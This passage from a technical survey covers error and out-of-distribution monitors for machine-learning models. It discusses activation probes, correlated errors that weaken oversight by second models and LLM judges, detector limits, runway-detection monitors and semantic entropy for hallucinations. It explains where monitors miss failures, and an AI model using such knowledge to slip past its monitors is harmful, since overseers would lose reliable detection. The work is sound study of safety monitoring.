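Activations might still help a small module. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They first built a strong error detector without activations, using the text of the question and answer, word probabilities, agreement among repeated answers and the model's stated confidence. They then added the activations and compared the AUROCs.

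In one task, the model had to give the catalogue code of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique, and an error was a code that did not exist. Activations alone detected these errors well, but adding them to the detector raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for one model and 0.004 for the other. A detector that read only the codes already had an AUROC of 0.983 for one of the models, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. The larger gain fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the model's full response to the detector, so some of the apparent benefit of the activations came from information already in the text.

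In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations on a question predict if it will answer correctly better than another model's activations do. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked as well. One reason is that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

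The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. The model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical ones. The 5% may be an overestimate, because if the other model's activations contain a signal of its own success, that signal gives the wrong prediction for every question in this subset. Still, the result suggests that a model's activations reveal something about whether that particular model can recall a fact.

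### What internal features leave out

A module that reads only activations also cannot distinguish between two inputs that produce the same activations, so it must give them the same doubt score. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains that training does not reward a network for preserving features shared by every training image. For example, representing the fact that an input is an X-ray does not help a network trained only on X-rays to classify them.

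Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that an idealised network, which keeps only the information it needs to predict the label, discards these features completely. They also tested real networks on 11 narrow collections of images. For colon tissue, they compared the trained network's features with those of DinoV2, a network trained on a wide variety of images. Each figure below is the share of unusual images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

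| Score | New classes of colon tissue | Images from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Distance from training images, trained network's features | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Distance from training images, DinoV2 features | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| DinoV2 check, then trained network's features | 41.5% | 0.2% |

The trained network's features still rejected about 87% of the images from other fields, so the network had not discarded all the relevant information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full collapse may not occur in practice and that they did not measure the lost information directly. Outside features from DinoV2 clearly helped, but they were worse at detecting new classes of colon tissue because DinoV2 had not learned the fine distinctions between tissues. Using both sets of features in sequence gave good results on images from other fields, with little loss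 in detecting new tissue classes.

The method is less effective when the training images vary widely. On a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, the two-step check still accepted 52.5% of images from other fields.

### Errors that the module and the model share

Buying or training a second model does not guarantee independent information, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise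 finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a second model gives a different answer misses more failures when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those, so the monitor misses about 13 of the primary model's 200 failures. If both are wrong on 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the monitor misses 60.

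Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one language model to grade other models' answers. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Adding more judges (models that assess another model's output) may help less than expected. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.44, since 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models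 and specialised decision models were also correlated.

Some errors are more specific to one model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. Only 9.6% of one model's consistent errors were also consistent errors for a larger model from another family. This is compatible with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong and offered just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly.

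Consistent errors are harder to detect from the model's own activations than inconsistent ones. On a set of science questions, a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as input) detected one model's inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.92 and its consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.79. Adding a probe on a second model given the same answer raised the AUROC on consistent errors to 0.87. Across four models and two datasets, the gains on consistent errors ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset.

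Tan and colleagues also tried different second models for one primary model. Two small ones each had an AUROC of 0.81 alone. The primary model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the small model from the same family raised this to 0.836, while adding the one from a different family raised it to 0.845. The difference is small and comes from a single dataset, but one would expect it if models from different families make more independent errors. A much larger second model, used alone, did better than either combination, with an AUROC of 0.87, so greater knowledge can matter more than a different family.

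Giving the checker different information may be more effective than choosing a different checker. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a judge's performance depends more on how it is connected to the task than on which model it is. In the runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, combining monitors that check different things improved safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains, so they mostly caught different failures. However, each added monitor also rejected additional correct outputs.

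Safety engineers have long required this kind of separation. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the standard IEC 61508 calls for sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must analyse failures that could affect both at once or spread from one to the other, and remove their causes.

### A better model can weaken its monitor

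A monitor's detection rate can vary even when it has its own sensors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a monitor that detected obstacles and braked using LiDAR (laser distance sensing), which the network did not use. They saved the network at several stages of training and drove each version through the same scenarios until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each drive with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, and counted the crashes it prevented.

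Researchers found that improving the network could reduce the share of crashes the monitor prevented. Further training could make the network safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe. Suppose the original network would cause 100 crashes over some distance and the monitor prevents 90 of them, leaving 10. After more training, the network would cause only 40, but a larger share would be of kinds the monitor cannot handle. If the monitor prevents 25, 15 crashes remain.

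The simulation was simple and the network was at an early stage of training, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The same thing can happen when engineers use a module's findings to correct the primary model, because the remaining errors are the ones the module could not find. A detection rate measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, so engineers need to retest the monitor after each round of training.

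## Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The modules in the last two sections learn from the primary model's mistakes, but engineers have no examples of its mistakes in untested conditions. Many monitors therefore check whether an input looks unlike the training data, which requires only ordinary data and no examples of errors. However, the model can handle an unusual input correctly, and it can also make mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data.

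### Kinds of unusual input

Researchers use several overlapping words for unusual inputs, not always consistently. An *outlier* does not fit the rest of its dataset and may be part of the training data. *Anomaly* is a broader word for any departure from normal behaviour, including events people want to find, such as fraud. A *novelty* is a new case that differs from training data assumed to be normal. An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the training data because it comes from a different source.

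Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may be a rare case from the usual source. For example, a scan of an oddly shaped skull from the usual hospital is an outlier, while a scan of a typical skull on a new type of machine is out-of-distribution.

Anomalies also differ in what makes them unusual:

- A *point anomaly* is unusual by itself, such as a card payment of $50,000.
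- A *contextual anomaly* is unusual only in its setting, such as a temperature of 25°C in a Norwegian January.
- A *collective anomaly* is a group of cases that are normal individually but unusual together, such as a hundred small payments within an hour.

A detector that examines one input at a time can find point anomalies. It can find contextual anomalies only if the input includes the context, and it misses collective anomalies.

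Out-of-distribution inputs mainly differ in whether they have changed appearance or new content. *Changed appearance*, or covariate shift, leaves the correct answer the same, as with fog, a blurred lens, or a cartoon of a cat instead of a photograph. *New content*, or semantic shift, usually means a class that was absent from training. A classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about an aeroplane, but it may recognise a cat in fog. Engineers usually want this, so they design networks to ignore many changes in appearance. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that this makes the network's output a poor signal of such changes.

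### Operating domain, training distribution and model scope

A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which its engineers specified that it should work. For the landing system that Dario and colleagues studied, it includes clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft within a certain range of positions and angles. Because engineers write these conditions down in advance, a monitor can check them with simple rules, often using sensors other than the camera.

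The *training distribution* is the source of the training data, and its boundary is much harder to define. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. A network's accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. There is no obvious step at which the images leave the training distribution. One could call a set of images out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition is clear, but it depends on the model and doesn't apply to single images.

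The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. If f(x) is the model's output for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, then

model scope = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Two models trained on the same data usually have different scopes. The definition of scope is exact, but engineers can apply it only to inputs whose correct answers they know. Even some of a model's training data can fall outside its scope, because classifiers often get some of their own training examples wrong, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes.

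*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines model scope differently. An input is in scope if the model's internal representation of it contains the meaningful features that the model's final stage relies on. If those features are missing, the monitor should discard the output, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence. A monitor can check for the features without knowing the correct answer, but the output could still be wrong when they are present. Below, model scope has the meaning used by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues.

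Training data can also fall outside the operating domain. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset were inside their operating domain, and removed the rest before training.

An input can be usual or unusual and the model's output right or wrong, which gives four cases. The examples are for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and most come from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues.

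| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled as another class |
| Unusual input | The same cat, heavily brightened but still labelled "cat" | A dinosaur, which is not one of the ten classes |

A monitor that detects unusual inputs perfectly would raise a false alarm on the brightened cat and miss the error on the frog.

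### Distance to the training data

A common type of detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. It usually measures this in the primary model's *features*, the activations of its second-to-last layer, because distances between raw pixels say little about what an image shows. With the *Mahalanobis distance*, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the primary model and record their features.
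2. Compute the average features μ_c of each class c, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. Record the features z of the new input.
4. Compute the squared distance to each class, (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ.
5. Use the smallest of these squared distances as the doubt score.

If the features vary independently, step 4 simplifies to subtracting the class average from the input for each feature, dividing by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the result and adding up the squares.

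Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two features. Cats average (2, 5) and dogs average (8, 5), and the features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in both classes.

| New input | Ordinary distance to nearest average | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cats | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | Doubt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (−1, 5) | 3 | (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25 | (9 ÷ 2)² = 20.25 | 2.25 |
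| B, at (2, 7) | 2 | (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 | (6 ÷ 2)² + (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 25 | 16 |

B is closer to the average cat than A is, but it has the higher doubt score because the second feature rarely varies that much. If the features follow bell curves, about 5% of cats and dogs lie more than 6.0 from their own class average on this squared scale. A threshold of 6.0 would trigger an alarm for B but not for A.

A *nearest-neighbour* detector uses the distance from a new input's features to those of, say, the tenth-closest training input as the doubt score. It does not assume that each class forms a single cluster with a simple shape, but it has to store and search the features of all the training inputs.

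Dario and colleagues count neither method as a check on the input, because both use the primary model's activations. A large distance may mean that the input is unusual, or that the model has processed an ordinary one incorrectly. Either is a reason for an alarm if the aim is to catch failures, but the alarm does not show which happened.

### Boxes around normal activations

A *box monitor* replaces the distance with a range check. For each class, engineers record the smallest and largest value of every feature over the training inputs. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if any feature is outside the range for the class the model has chosen. If the cats' features run from −2 to 6 and from 4 to 6, input A is inside the box and input B is outside. The check requires very little computation and no threshold. But a box also includes corners that contain no training data, so some versions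 first group the features into clusters and draw a smaller box around each.

One odd training example can make a box much larger. If the classifier mistook a dog for a cat in a training image with features (3, 7.5), the second range would extend to 7.5 and input B would no longer trigger an alarm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out training examples that the primary model gets wrong, which takes almost no work. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these lay far from the rest of their class. Over 54 tests on several datasets and networks, leaving such images out raised the average detection rate slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68.

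### Reconstruction error and likelihood

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Engineers train it on ordinary data to make the copy as close as possible to the original. At run time, the doubt score is the average squared difference between the original and the copy. A pixel with a value of 0.8 that comes back as 0.5 has a squared difference of 0.09. The autoencoder learns patterns that let it compress ordinary inputs, and these should fit unusual inputs less well, giving them higher scores. But some unusual inputs, such as a picture of a blank wall, are very easy to compress, so they may have a low score.

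A *density model* estimates how probable each possible input is under the training distribution. A low probability density, or *likelihood*, suggests that an input is unusual. This method can fail badly, even though it seems the most direct. Li, Lu and colleagues cite Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that such models can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to ordinary ones.

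One reason is that the most likely input may be very different from a typical one. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, as a CIFAR-10 photograph does, and each number independently follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image has a 0 in every position, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it. A detector that rejects only inputs with low likelihood would accept the all-zero image, although practically no sample looks like it.

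The other reason is that to decide where an input came from, a detector has to compare its likelihood under the training distribution with its likelihood under the alternative, and a density model of the training data gives only the first. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary data that follow a bell curve around 0 and unusual data that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the ordinary data is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC for detecting the unusual data is 0.855. A model centred very far to the left fits the ordinary data badly, but its AUROC is 0.921, because its likelihood always falls as the value rises and higher values are more likely to be unusual.

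With real images too, a model that fits ordinary data better can be worse at detecting unusual inputs. The Mahalanobis method in effect fits a density model to the features, and its detection of unusual images steadily improved as Li, Lu and colleagues deliberately made that model fit ImageNet's features less well.

### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested how many failures a monitor would catch if it detected unusual inputs perfectly. They simulated this monitor using labels that showed which test images came from outside the training distribution. They used 27 test collections and two networks for each. When the unusual images belonged to new classes, the monitor's median detection rate for failures was below 0.93, because the networks also made errors on ordinary images. The rate was even lower when only the images' appearance had changed, and in those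 tests the monitor also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

Even 0.93 probably overstates the detector's performance, because it depends on how many unusual images the test includes. Suppose a test has 10,000 ordinary images, of which the model gets 6% wrong, and 10,000 images from new classes, all of which it gets wrong. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 failures, or 94%. If only 1% of inputs in actual use come from new classes, 10,000 inputs include 100 failures on new classes and 594 on ordinary images. The same detector then catches 100 of the 694 failures, or 14%.

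Testing on unusual inputs can also lead engineers to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues ranked six monitors by how well they detected unusual inputs and again by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. For example, the box monitor had the highest detection rate for errors but not for unusual inputs. The researchers conclude that tests should always score monitors on errors, which is easy because the usual test collections include the correct answers.

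### Why real detectors miss unusual inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues argue separately that most detectors do not measure unusualness. Distance methods measure whether the features are far from those seen in training. Scores such as softmax confidence and energy measure whether the model is uncertain between its known classes. An unusual input can pass both checks. In the worked example, an aeroplane could have features of (2.5, 5.2), which would give it a doubt score of 0.22, lower than that of most cats.

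They demonstrated this with a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but its training task didn't require it to tell cats from dogs. When they tested it on dogs, detection using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

To find out how much of the problem comes from the features, researchers trained a simple classifier on features from both ordinary and unusual images. A real detector lacks this advantage because nobody knows in advance what the unusual inputs will be. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from a difficult set of new classes. Its AUROC stayed below 0.95 with features from the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet.

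Detectors also do worse than their features would allow, because most features are irrelevant to any one kind of unusual input. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped on one dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers cannot choose them in advance.

Confidence scores can also be low for ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, each with a valid label. Confidence-type scores separated these photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This matters less for a monitor meant to detect failures, because the model may well get an ambiguous photograph wrong.

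Li, Lu and colleagues tested several proposed remedies:

- *Outlier exposure* trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images. It improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced the network's accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The remedy therefore caused new failures.
- An extra class for "anything else" helped only with inputs similar to the examples of that class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
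- Estimates of knowledge uncertainty became less useful as the training set grew. With enough data, a model can be certain about how to separate its known classes, but unknown classes still exist.

Li, Lu and colleagues' claim that the whole approach is misguided may be too strong for inputs that differ greatly from the training data, since DinoV2 features revealed nearly all such inputs in Yang and colleagues' colon-tissue tests. Li, Lu and colleagues agree that training on broad data usually helps. New classes that closely resemble the old ones are harder to detect, and people are also most likely to overlook mistakes on them.

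### Limits on what a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that there are limits to how well any algorithm can detect unusual inputs. They studied whether a detector trained only on ordinary data gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as the data grow. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that this is impossible in general if ordinary and unusual inputs can overlap.

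For example, suppose 10% of ordinary inputs fall in a region R, and half of all inputs at run time are unusual. In one case, all the unusual inputs fall in R. In another, none of them do, and they are easy to recognise. The best detector rejects R in the first case, with an error rate of 5%, and accepts it in the second, with an error rate of 0%. But the training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm cannot use them to choose the right detector. Always rejecting R makes the error rate 5 percentage points higher than necessary in the second case, while always accepting R makes it 45 points higher than necessary in the first.

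Detecting unusual inputs can be impossible even if they never overlap with ordinary ones. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls into a gap might be unusual or might be an ordinary one that the sample missed. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, learning is possible in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

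Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between ordinary and unusual inputs is not enough for detection, but show that some further assumptions make it possible. For example, suppose every unusual input is more than some known distance τ from every ordinary one. A detector can then safely accept everything within τ of a training example, because no unusual input can be that close. As the training set grows, the accepted area covers more of the ordinary inputs. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Detection is also possible if the probability density of one of the two kinds of input changes smoothly enough.

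This rule is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector, so the result helps explain why such detectors often work. It also shows that they depend on features that separate different kinds of input. In the features of the network that had never learned about dogs, cats and dogs were almost no distance apart, so no safe value of τ would exist. An adversary who chooses the inputs can also defeat the primary model and the detector together.

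### When nobody has seen the failures

The best argument for novelty detection is that engineers may have only ordinary data to train on. A module trained on past errors can recognise similar errors, but it has no examples from situations that have not yet occurred, such as a new type of vehicle appearing on the road. A detector trained on ordinary data, which are available from the start, might still react to something new.

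The lack of examples also makes such a detector hard to test. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a system's intended conditions. Engineers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms on ordinary data and compare detectors on particular collections of unusual inputs. But they cannot measure what share of all future unusual inputs a detector will catch, so a novelty detector cannot provide that number for a safety case.

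The paper contrasts this with checks on known conditions. Suppose a system is designed for German roads, and half of the cases outside its intended conditions occur because the car has left the country. If a location check detects 99% of those, it detects at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all cases outside the intended conditions. Engineers can calculate this because they know where the border is and can estimate how often cars cross it.

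Guérin, Delmas and colleagues object to testing a monitor on whether it recognises unusual inputs, but not to building one without examples of failure. Engineers can train the monitor on ordinary data, then test it on correct outputs and all known errors, including errors on ordinary inputs. This test does not cover unknown failures, but it shows whether the monitor catches known ones and how many correct outputs it rejects.

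### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues (2026) tested how checks on the operating domain, the input and the model's internals work together. Their primary model, a small version of the common object detector YOLOv5, has to find the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the model missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a rectangle that matched the true one too poorly. The area shared by the two rectangles had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

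The three monitors work as follows:

- The operating-domain monitor uses the aircraft's position and angles, which would come from GPS and motion sensors. It raises an alarm if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or is rolling by more than 10 degrees. It has no data on the weather.
- The input monitor measures four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
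- The internals monitor is a box monitor that checks the logits of each runway the model detects. Its boxes contain only logits from correct detections in training.

On the normal test images, the model made errors on 20.2% of images. The last three columns below follow from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors among accepted images |
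|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain + input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| Operating domain + internals | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| Input + internals | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
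| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the model's errors, but they also rejected many images that the model got right, amounting to 31.1% of all images. They rejected 41% of the images overall, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors on average. The error rate was 17.7% on the images they accepted, only slightly lower than the 20.2% on all images.

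Most of this improvement came from the internals monitor. The other two monitors rejected correct and incorrect outputs at nearly the same rate, and with only about 447 errors in the test, the small differences could be due to chance. Dario and colleagues see the combined safety gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the combined detection rate of 48% does not show that each monitor catches a different kind of error, because three independent monitors with the same individual detection rates would together catch about 51% of the errors.

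These figures are a slightly unfair measure of the operating-domain monitor, because it is meant to stop the system from running outside its specified conditions. An engineer may want it to reject an image taken from the wrong angle even if the model finds the runway. But the results show that such a monitor should not be treated as a way to find the model's mistakes.

In another experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so they tested only the input and internals monitors. The table gives rates calculated from their results for the lowest and highest levels.

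| Corruption | Model's error rate | Input monitor, detection rate | Input monitor, false-alarm rate | Internals monitor, detection rate | Internals monitor, false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, low | 28.1% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Brightness, high | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur, low | 24.6% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Defocus blur, high | 61.6% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
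| Fog, low | 24.2% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Fog, high | 29.3% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, low | 27.2% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, high | 40.7% | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Noise, low | 31.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, high | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

Under heavy noise, the input monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. In every row, its detection rate is close to its false-alarm rate, so it detected corruption but didn't identify which corrupted images the model got wrong. It is more useful when normal and corrupted images are mixed. If half the images were normal and half had heavy noise, it would catch 84% of the errors and reject 34% of the correct outputs, because the errors would be concentrated among the noisy images.

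Under heavy noise, the internals monitor missed 94% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs, which is much worse than chance. Dario and colleagues explain that anything that disturbs the model can also disturb a monitor that relies on it. The monitor checks the logits of detected runways, so another, simpler reason may be that it has nothing to check when noise makes the model miss the runway completely.

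Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the internals monitor on the rest. They accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because these should be rare. This is reasonable for heavy noise, where the model is usually wrong, and for fog, which is outside the specified operating domain. It is harder to justify for low noise, where the model was right on 68% of the images and the input monitor rejected nearly all of them. Even on normal images, the researchers consider the loss of correct outputs too high for safety-critical systems.

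## Modules that judge the output of language models

The monitors described so far are for models that output classes, numbers or rectangles. A language model outputs free text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each token. These probabilities make a poor doubt score because they depend on wording as well as content. Suppose a model can answer a question about France's capital with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their entropy is 1.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), almost the maximum for three outputs, even though all three give the same answer.

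Length distorts the probabilities too, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 50 tokens has 0.005. Engineers usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, but an average can hide one doubtful word in a long answer. If one token has a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.99, the average (converted back to a probability) is 0.63 for 5 tokens and 0.95 for 50.

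Long answers can also be partly right. A biography may give the correct date of birth and an invented prize, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. The same is true of programs written by agents. Researchers call fluent but false statements *hallucinations*, and many now try to score each claim or name separately.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how much the meaning of an answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The procedure needs no training:

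1. Sample ten answers to the question from the primary model, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first answer in every existing group. If each of the two implies the other in the context of the question, they mean the same thing and the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group, either from the probabilities of its answers or simply as its share of the ten answers.
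4. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, and use it as the doubt score.

Another language model makes the comparisons in step 2. If the ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1, the semantic entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

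Counting answers works about as well as using their probabilities, so a monitor can apply the method to a closed product that returns only text.

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A misconception the model learned from its training data will usually produce the same wrong answer every time. Adding a probe on a second model, as Tan, Sun and colleagues do, can catch some of these consistent errors.

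Semantic entropy can also be high when a model's answers are correct. For example, a request to name a French river has many correct answers. In an example from the paper, a model was asked when a television service launched and answered "1 October 1998" twice and "1998" once. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the answer as a confabulation.

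Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, using 400 test questions from each of five collections. They counted every wrong answer as a failure, including errors a model made consistently. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings and 0.698 for prompting the model with its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one is true. The prompting method improved as the models got larger, so its gap with semantic entropy might be smaller for today's models.

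The main drawback is that sampling ten extra answers takes roughly ten times the computation, and even ten may be too few. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will agree in 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of cases. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy that needs 41% fewer samples, on average, for the same performance.

Checking long texts takes still more computation. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each one into factual claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three times, so each claim required 18 new answers. The doubt score for a claim is the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, averaged over the six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether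 each claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims, 45 of them false, about 21 people. Most of the method's errors came from badly chosen questions.

### Cheaper modules that learn

A trained module can avoid the extra sampling. It can be trained the way error predictors usually are, but labels are harder to obtain because someone has to decide which parts of a text are false.

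| Module | What it reads | Labels | Extra cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability head | The question, as processed by the primary model | Whether each of many sampled answers was right | One extra output |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations at one token | Whether semantic entropy was high or low | Almost none |
| Uncertainty head | How strongly each token draws on the few before it, and token probabilities | GPT-4o's verdict on each claim | 5% more time, plus splitting the text into claims |
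| Entity probe | Activations at every token | Claude's verdict on each name, date or citation, after a web search | Almost none |

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a head to estimate the probability that a model can answer a given question correctly. If seven of ten sampled answers to a training question are right, the best estimate is 0.7. The estimates were good overall, and they rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint. The head scores the question rather than a particular answer, so a monitor can use it to refuse before the model writes anything, but can't use it to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

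Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. For each training question, they stored the model's activations at one token, sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a simple classifier to predict a question's group from the activations. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can use any collection of questions.

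The probe predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It worked nearly as well on activations from the end of the question, before the answer began. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

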